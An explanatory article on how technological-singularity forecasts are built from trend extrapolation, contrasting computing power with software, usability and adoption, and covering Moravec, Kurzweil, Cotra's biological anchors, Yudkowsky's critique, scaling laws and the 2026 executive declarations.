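# Singularity forecasts and the choice of trend: computing power, software, usability and adoption

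## What a singularity forecast claims and what its critics say it leaves out

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or control, usually because machines have begun to improve themselves. Many forecasters date it by trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast something has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that rate. Since the 1980s, they have most often used computing power. Its growth is loosely called Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

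Critics of these forecasts object more to the choice of trend than to the arithmetic. Processors are one part of a computer system, and computer systems are one part of an economy. Software, its users and the firms that employ them may all change more slowly than chips, and a date based on chips alone would then be too early.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the method back to before the computer, to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later applied the law to human thought, and in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" came later, from the mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958.

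### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first worked-out argument for the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. His argument relies on a first machine and on each improvement making at least one further improvement possible on average, rather than on a trend line. If better machines become harder to design faster than the designers become more intelligent, the process would die out.

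Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from intelligence to prediction. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be driving events and we could no more foresee what they would do than see into a black hole. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper: a steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion like Good's, and competition, since people who see how much they could gain from superintelligent machines will do anything to be first.

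The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious use of trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, dates he repeated in 2024. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly at first and then levels off. But he argues that a faster-growing technology then replaces it, so that technology as a whole follows what Fisher and Severini describe as "a cascade of S-curves" and keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and he extends it back past the microchip to the origin of life and earlier. Unlike Good's singularity, his also includes people merging with their machines.

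These versions are hard to reconcile. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil continues the same smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, where Good expected a sudden upswing and Vinge thought prediction fails. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, is more conciliatory. He finds superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in every careful account, and he notes that acceleration always means growth in some quantity, though the quantity varies from author to author. For Good it is intelligence, and for Kurzweil the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The economist Robin Hanson uses the rate of economic growth, the futurist Alvin Toffler the total output of goods and services, and the physicist Eric Chaisson the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. Eden's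 list does not include the quality of software, its ease of use or the share of firms that have adopted it, except so far as these affect economic output.

### Which curves contain a singular point

The debate turns on three shapes of growth, and only one of them has a singular point in the mathematical sense.

In exponential growth, a quantity increases in proportion to its size, so its doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts out like an exponential curve, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. It is usually modeled as a logistic curve. The table shows one example of each. All three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

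| Year | Exponential, 2^(t/10) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t/20) | S-curve, 10/(1 + 9·(4/9)^(t/10)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 10.0 |

The hyperbolic column reaches infinity in year 20 because its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, an infinite series that adds up to 20. Good's loop can produce this kind of growth if machines that are twice as good at research need only half as long for the next doubling. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop holding by year 20.

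The exponential column passes a thousand in year 100 and a million in year 200, and it stays finite in every year after that. It also has no bend. The place where the line seems to turn sharply upwards on a chart depends on the height of the axis, and a chart that runs to a later year shows the turn later. Observers in year 50 and year 90 would both see a flat past and a steep future, in exactly the same proportions.

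An exponential curve doesn't itself supply a date, so forecasters usually choose a level in advance and see when the curve crosses it. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from this method. His level, measured in computations per second, is meant to represent the point at which machine intelligence exceeds that of all humanity, and the forecast depends on whether that level is the right one.

In year 5 of the table, the three curves are within a tenth of one another, so someone with data from only the first ten years could hardly tell which curve they were seeing.

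### The case against forecasting from processors

A forecaster who extends a series of processor speeds has measured operations per second, but is predicting a machine that outthinks people, or change too quick for people to follow. The forecaster therefore has to assume that programmers will turn the extra operations into extra ability, that people will manage to use that ability, and that firms, hospitals and governments will reorganize their work around it, all at roughly the rate that chips improve. Each assumption concerns a separate trend with its own history, and the processor series provides no evidence about any of them. Where the steps depend on one another, the slowest limits the speed of the whole. If a job takes one hour of calculation and nine hours of reading, discussion and approval, an infinitely fast chip only cuts it from ten hours to nine.

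According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that a transformation of this kind requires present technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible. The critic can accept both conditions and still dispute the date, because the trends on the chart may continue while others that nobody charted fall behind.

Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, made the same distinction in a July 2026 interview, which appears in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He thinks the frontier of AI is accelerating very fast, but on deployment he has "a lot of sympathy" with the economists. He says AI already helps greatly with writing code and is starting to help in law and call centres, but companies will need a good while to work out how to restructure around it. He recalls that, many years ago, people expected driverless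 taxis everywhere.

A forecaster has at least five trends to choose from:

- Compute is the amount of calculation available or in use, in operations or operations per second. Forecasters often divide it by price.
- Software covers what programs get out of the hardware. One measure is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same result with less compute. Another is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate.
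- Usability is how quickly, correctly and comfortably people can do what they want with a system.
- Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology. Its depth is how much of their work they use it for, and economists speak of diffusion when they also mean the changes in work and organisation that come with its spread.
- Economic output is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces. It picks up the other four only after they have affected what people make and sell.

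The choice of trend partly determines the shape of the curve, so the shape alone is not a finding about the future. The share of firms using a technology cannot exceed 100%, so adoption has to level off, and a chart of adoption alone will never show a singularity, whatever happens in the world. Computing power has no such limit within reach, so extrapolating it will always give enormous numbers a few decades out.

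Some singularity forecasters do address the slower trends. Kurzweil charted how fast people adopted earlier inventions and responded to the objection about software, so critics dispute whether his answers are good enough. Vinge's point about competition is a claim about how people and institutions behave, though he did not quantify it. Good used no hardware series, and the criticism applies to his version only if self-improvement has to involve users and firms. If machines can design their successors inside a single laboratory, it matters much less how quickly other businesses change their procedures. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, by contrast, cannot happen unless people adopt the technology.

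### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, several technology executives who had been forecasting the singularity announced that it had begun. A claim about the present should rest on a measurement, and the executives' measurements differ considerably.

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The news report defines the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's sense, but Altman's quoted remarks include no definition or figure. According to a fuller account in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he added that AI has advanced along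 an exponential curve without any single tipping point. An exponential curve has no such point, so his description gives no reason to single out July 2026. He had said much the same in a June 2025 essay that placed humanity "past the event horizon".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a more careful case in a speech to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He described the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology until people struggle to keep up, and said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). His evidence is what AI systems have done, rather than growth in computing power. They have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch, identified drug candidates and operated laboratory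 equipment. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

Clark's case therefore rests on evidence about software, along with one figure for output from inside his own firm. This evidence does not meet his definition, which concerns the pace of science as a whole. Clark speaks of "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, but examples do not establish a rate. He also offered an economic figure. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. This projection comes from an internal Anthropic model and holds only under certain conditions, including that the technology keeps improving.

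Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made the only declaration backed by business data. They told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they conceded that the term is fuzzy. Jeremy Kahn (2026) obtained the company's figures for *Welcome to the singularity*. Incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for founding companies, had more than doubled. New sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, the largest jump Stripe had seen, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These figures measure adoption and output, which critics accuse forecasters of leaving out. However, they cover one company's customers over less than a year, and a jump of 50% is compatible with all three curves in the table.

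Hassabis was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered that phrase safer in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he went through the available definitions himself. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, that they have not merged with computers, and that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. He tested current AI against Good's standard by listing ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, and he counted no more than two that it could do.

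Marcus wrote in July, before Clark's speech and before OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers online in October. An unreleased model produced all of them. Kahn reports that the papers address more than 370 open problems, some famous. He also cites an estimate that mathematicians will need months, and perhaps years, to work through the proofs and understand them.

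## How growth in computing power is turned into a date

Most forecast dates for human-level machines come from the method Kurzweil used to get 2045, which is to project when computing power will reach a threshold. The threshold for these dates is lower than his and is an estimate of how much computing a mind needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec was using this method by 1974, and forecasters still use versions of it. To get from such a date to a singularity, a forecaster has to add a claim about what the machines will do next, as Good did.

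### The crossing-date formula

The forecaster begins by measuring how many operations per second a fixed sum of money has bought over the years. If the number doubles at regular intervals, the length of the interval is the doubling time, D. The next step is to estimate how many operations per second a mind needs, usually by studying the brain. The forecaster then counts the doublings that separate today's figure from the required one and multiplies them by D:

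t = t₀ + D · log₂(needed / current)

Here t₀ is the year of the current figure, and the logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings.

Suppose a mind needs a thousand times as many operations per second as $1,000 buys today, and computing power per dollar doubles every 1.5 years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the date is about 15 years away. If the estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times too low, the increase needed is ten-thousandfold, which takes 13.3 doublings and makes the date only five years later. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of every doubling. If computing power per dollar doubles every three years instead, the original 15 years become 30.

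The logarithm makes the date look robust, because neuroscientists can disagree about the brain's computing power by a factor of a hundred and the forecast moves by only a decade. But the formula dates only the hardware. To forecast an intelligent machine, one must also assume that enough computing power yields intelligence, or at least that someone will write the software soon after the hardware exists. This assumption is not an input to the formula, so a forecaster can vary every input without testing it. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter acknowledged it openly in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he traced the optimism of the time to a belief that a single computer would match the brain in 20 to 30 years and that "software will not lag far behind".

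In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of one such forecast, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a parody to show what can go wrong. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. He observes that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and he assumes that ship length doubles every 18 years. He believes the Moon is 350,000 metres across, so ships have to grow 1,750-fold. That takes 10.8 doublings, so he predicts spaceships in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to match the median date in the forecast he was reviewing. The scientist's arithmetic is correct, but space travel depended on rockets, and the length of ships gave him no information about those.

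Computing power is a better trend to extrapolate than the length of ships, and forecasters had several reasons for choosing it. The series is long, steady and easy to measure. Moravec's chart covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators, and it kept rising through the mid-1970s, when experienced engineers wrote that growth would soon end. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, says that compute is a key bottleneck and gives forecasters something concrete to measure when estimating when advanced AI will arrive. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Alexander quotes, argues that compute probably accounts for more of AI's progress than human labour does, because over the field's history compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few.

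John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, disputed this premise from the start. He held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, forecasters could not derive a date from growth in computing power.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his estimates changed. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at a trillion (10¹²) operations per second. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that powerful in about ten years, but nobody started one. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he worked from the retina, the part of the nervous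 system he could best compare with a computer vision program. Scaling up by the number of neurons, he got 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain.

Accounts differ on the date attached to this figure. Yudkowsky (2021), a critic of the forecast, describes it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as predicting strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec recalls predicting that a $10,000 computer would have that much power by about 2020 or 2030. Both dates can come from the same curve, because the largest machines reach any given level of power many years before affordable ones do. But they are different forecasts, and only the one for 2010 has clearly failed.

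Ten years later, Moravec (1998) repeated the exercise in more detail in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the figure for the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power for chess, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to the game. The check adds little support to the estimate because he had no separate evidence for Kasparov's fraction.

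Moravec also argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person, so the relevant date was when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough. He put that in the 2020s, and he expected machines to match people even at movement and social interaction within about half a century. The date depends heavily on the doubling time, D. He wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every 24 months after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, and that $1,000 bought a million instructions per second in 1990. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes 26.6 doublings, which would take until 2017 at the fastest of his three rates, 2030 at the middle one and 2043 at the slowest. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, which adds only three to seven years.

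According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. His date for human-level AI is 2029, six years later, which leaves some time for software. His estimate of the brain's power is 2,000 times Moravec's from 1988, but at a doubling time of 1.5 years, computers would make up the difference in only 16 years. He expected the doublings to speed up after 2023. By 2049 a $1,000 computer would have ten billion times the power of a brain, which requires a doubling about every nine months. By 2059 the same computing power would cost one cent, which requires a doubling about every seven months over the following decade.

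At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky put his complaint about the smooth curve to Kurzweil, who answered that the machines' faster research was what would keep Moore's law on track. They disagree about what the doubling time, D, depends on. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and computers take over the research, then each doubling takes half as long as the last and the growth is hyperbolic. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity. The crossing-date formula treats D as fixed, so it stops being informative at the date it is used to calculate.

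Supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, the year Moravec had forecast. Yudkowsky says this happened in 2008. Moravec says that several had passed that level by the early 2000s, and that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into one for about $6 million. There was still no human-level AI by 2010, so the simplest version of the premise, that intelligence follows as soon as any machine has the power of a brain, failed a fair test.

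Moravec could reply that AI researchers never had such machines, which is how his 1998 paper had already explained the field's disappointments. The power of computers grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, because research groups multiplied and bought ever cheaper machines. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In their exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computing power he meant. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, Hanson pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. If it depends on the most powerful machine available to any researcher, the forecaster should chart a different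 series, which would give a different date.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than her estimate for a brain, but it was not intelligent. In modern machine learning the main expense comes before a system is used, when developers train a neural network by adjusting it on a huge number of examples. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) therefore estimates the total number of operations in a training run instead of the number per second.

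Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. She took a figure near the middle and multiplied it by ten to get 10¹⁶, assuming that engineers would do somewhat worse than nature. She then made six estimates of the computation required for training, the "anchors" of the title, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | Operations in training | Weight |
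|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What a brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| What all nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The first three of the six estimates differ in how long the network must wait to find out whether it did well. That wait might be seconds for someone playing a slot machine and ten years for someone founding a company. The estimate based on growing up multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ operations per second for each animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm. The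 remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of an operation would halve about every 2.5 years, better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, and the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of national output. The date when the budget would cover the cost differs for each anchor. Combined, the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

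The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, yet Alexander found that four of the six produce dates within twenty years of 2050. He also gave more weight to the childhood anchor, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth, slower improvement in chips and faster improvement in algorithms. Together these changes moved the median to about 2065. Any calculation that divides the logarithm of an uncertain number by a fast rate of growth should be this stable, so the stability does not by itself show that the forecast is sound.

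### Yudkowsky's objection and how it has fared

Yudkowsky wrote his reply as a dialogue in which he argues with fictional versions of Moravec and of Open Philanthropy. He holds that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters can chart only the first. The computing power required falls as knowledge grows, so at some point the rising supply will meet it. He concludes that human-level AI is coming, but that the year can't be known while the other two quantities are unknown. In his view, careful work on the retina or on Moore's law doesn't help, because it refines only the quantity that forecasters can already chart.

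He also argues that biology is a poor guide to how much computing power AI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is clearly silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about it. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had systematically improved as its power consumption rose, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computing power meets those conditions. His defence relies less on the brain and more on the performance of real AI systems, which is stronger evidence.

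Cotra's model already included a steady improvement in algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought this missed how the field advances. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every two to three years, researchers could have reproduced any AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power. He argued that the methods of 2006 could not have used that much. His example was the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry of 2007 averaged 107 separate models, because nobody yet had a standard way to improve one model's answers by giving it far more computing power. He expected further changes of approach and thought they would bring the date forward, since researchers look for the way to reach a goal that takes the fewest resources.

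He was more critical of the date itself. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always forecast strong AI about thirty years ahead, and a 2020 report with a median in the early 2050s fits that pattern. The evidence for Platt's rule is mixed. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, the rule matched them poorly until he excluded every prediction later than 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years away.

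Yudkowsky's case is weakest on the direction of the error. On the early reading, Moravec's forecast was too soon, and a new approach may need more computing power than the old one, as deep learning did. Yudkowsky accepted this objection in part and split his claim in two. He argued that the biological estimates provide almost no information about timing and, separately, he thought 2050 was too late.

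In 2022 Alexander found the doubts about biology and about changes of approach persuasive, but he thought the report still had some value. Natural and artificial systems are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency, and Shulman had convinced him that researchers tend to find the right methods once they have the computing power to experiment. In 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he sided with Cotra on the method and with Yudkowsky on the date. Progress since 2020 had come mainly from giant data centres, and no radical change of approach had made the measurements useless. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to suspect that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond that level. But Cotra's median of the 2050s looked about twenty years too late.

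The kind of AI whose arrival Cotra was trying to predict does not exist yet, so Alexander measures her error against current expectations, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If those are also wrong, her date may yet look better.

### What more computing power has bought

The crossing-date method assumes that computing power produces intelligence once it reaches some threshold. A singularity also requires intelligence to keep growing quickly after that. The computer scientist Edward Felten and the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that it would. They argue that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* lists Thorstad's examples as chess, Go, protein folding, and the prediction of weather and oil reserves. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on a circuit has grown 33-millionfold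 in fifty years, and that nobody believes computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

Moravec's own evidence fits this pattern, although he meant it to support the opposite conclusion. According to his 1998 paper, a vision program can track a white line with a million instructions per second, a patch of grey with ten million and a road with a hundred million, and it can form a rough sense of three-dimensional space with a billion. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last. His chart of computer chess runs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could examine rose ten-millionfold. That is about 80 rating points for each doubling, and somewhat fewer if we allow for the better ideas and opening libraries that also helped.

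Whether such gains are small depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, so a gain of 80 points multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Measured by odds instead of rating points, chess strength has grown exponentially along with computing power, only more slowly. Thorstad replies that advocates of the singularity have not offered any measure of intelligence that improves exponentially and consistently. The time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is now a candidate, having risen from seconds to hours. It is still uncertain how well it represents intelligence.

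Linear gains in ability weaken the case for a later intelligence explosion more than they weaken the forecast of when machines will reach the human level. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of ability, and the doublings continue at a regular pace, ability rises in a straight line and passes the human level at a definite time. After that, self-improving machines would need ever larger increases in computing power for each further step. A reader who commented on the summary objected that progress could still accelerate if the machines' research effort grew faster than the difficulty of the research. Thorstad's examples don't rule this out, because people did nearly all the research in each one.

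More computing power can also improve any one method only up to a limit. In the discussion that Alexander reports, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3, however large its computer. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computing power improves it, and gains very little beyond that. New algorithms make better use of each operation, but their larger contribution may be to extend this range. On this view, a steady relation between computing power and ability over several decades depends on a supply of new algorithms, which a chart of chips does not show.

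### Scaling laws and the growth of training compute

For the present generation of neural networks, researchers have measured the relation over a wide range. A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's errors decline as its developers use more compute, more data or a larger network. For compute it usually has the form

L = a · C^(−b)

where C is the number of operations in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. The constants a and b come from training a series of smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a thousandfold increase lowers it by 29%.

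Under a law of this shape, returns diminish, as Felten and Thorstad say, because each further percentage cut in the loss requires multiplying the compute again. But the returns are predictable, so a developer can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. Moravec's short list of vision programs could not support such predictions. Alexander judges that the laws have mostly held so far.

Scaling laws don't supply the missing number in the crossing-date formula, because they predict loss, and there is no accepted value of the loss at which a model becomes able to run a laboratory or a company. Cotra used scaling laws to work out how much training a brain-sized network would need, but took the size of the network from biology. In its 2026 model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead extends METR's time horizons to estimate the compute required for an AI that could replace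 a company's software engineers. This bases the estimate on the performance of existing models, which directly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about biology. The forecaster still has to decide how long a task such an AI must be able to complete, and to assume that the trend continues up to that length.

Alexander takes his figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what companies plan to do next. On these figures, the compute used in a leading training run grows 3.6-fold a year, doubling about every six and a half months. Better algorithms also multiply the value of each operation by 3.0 a year, for a combined growth of about 10.7-fold. Cotra had in effect assumed a combined growth of 3.6-fold, the same as Crox's figure for compute alone. That estimate was too low mainly because it assumed too little progress in algorithms.

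The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's middle anchor is 10³³. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 18 years, in 2038, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in just under ten. Cotra's own median was later than 2038 because she expected budgets to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave some weight to higher anchors. Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

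Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, it contributes a factor of about 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of 2.7 has to come from bigger budgets and longer training runs, and neither can grow at that rate for very long. If all of it came from spending, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to more than the world's annual economic output within twelve years.

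## Whether software keeps pace with hardware

According to John Crox's figures, better algorithms contribute nearly as much to AI's progress each year as growth in compute does. Critics of the early singularity forecasts had argued that software hardly improved, so a computer with the power of a brain would arrive long before anyone could write the software for a mind.

### Lanier's manifesto and its forerunners

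The complaint that software lags behind hardware is almost as old as the software industry. At a 1968 NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, some participants coined the term "software crisis" for projects that ran late and over budget and produced unreliable programs. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed more powerful computers, which he said had turned programming from a mild problem into a gigantic one.

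Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" that better tools would not end the software crisis. He divided a programmer's difficulties into accidental ones, such as clumsy languages and slow machines, and essential ones, which come from working out exactly what a complicated program should do. Tools mostly remove the accidental difficulties. If these take up half the work, even a perfect tool only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed most of the accidental difficulties, and he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He added that comparing software with hardware was unfair, because no other technology had ever improved as fast as computer hardware.

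In "A Plea for Lean Software" (1995), Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss designer of the Pascal programming language, popularised the claim, now called Wirth's law, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. He wrote that a text editor of the early 1970s could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory, while its successors needed a hundred times as much. He blamed haste and the habit of adding features. Unlike Brooks, he thought the problem was avoidable, and he had helped to build a compact operating system, Oberon, to prove it.

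Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, used these complaints to argue against the singularity in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He accepted that the computing power available for a given cost doubled about every year and a half. But he thought programmers had not become much better at writing software, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science". He also described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs became slower and more bloated until they used up whatever the new machines offered. Before computers can design their successors, somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and he saw no evidence that people could.

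Lanier's main explanation is that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small mistake or mismatch can stop a whole program. Changing old code is therefore risky and expensive, and programmers tend to keep it and build on top of it, which he calls lock-in. His example was Unix, an operating system he had hated in the 1970s. By 2000 it had returned, as Linux, as the great hope of the industry. As a program grows, it contains more old code, and programmers spend more time reconciling pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. They could plan ahead to make their successors' work easier, but faster chips push companies to release new versions quickly.

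He also argued that problems grow as processors get faster. Around 1990 he had a laptop that indexed all his files in about an hour. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop, but had to leave the same job running overnight. Part of the reason was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. The rest was that the number of steps in a task can grow faster than the amount of data. If processors become a hundred times faster over ten years and people store a hundred times as much data, a task whose number of steps is proportional to the amount of data takes as long as before. If the number of steps is proportional to the square of the amount, the machine has 10,000 times as many steps to perform, and the task takes a hundred times as long.

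Some of Lanier's colleagues thought lock-in could be overcome by a neural network that would run on top of Linux, grow with Moore's law and eventually rewrite the operating system beneath it. Lanier replied that in every known system, the layers that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Later progress in neural networks counts against this part of his argument. They have gone from recognising digits to writing mathematical proofs without replacing the operating systems they run on.

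His conclusion was more guarded than his rhetoric. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves open the possibility that new ideas could solve them. He also admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Programmers had begun to rely heavily on statistical methods for both tasks.

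### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, dismissed much of this as "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people who struggle with a technology every day to underestimate its future progress. In response to the concern about brittleness, he pointed to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, which are complex and very rarely fail. These examples show that reliable software is possible, but such programs have a narrow purpose and developers spend unusual amounts of time and money on them.

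On slowness, he invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding new functions, and that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users stopped. He also compared speech recognition programs. In 1985, $5,000 bought one that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. That is 10,000 times as many words per dollar, a doubling about every fourteen months. The product improved enormously, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from software, because the 2001 program also ran on a much faster computer.

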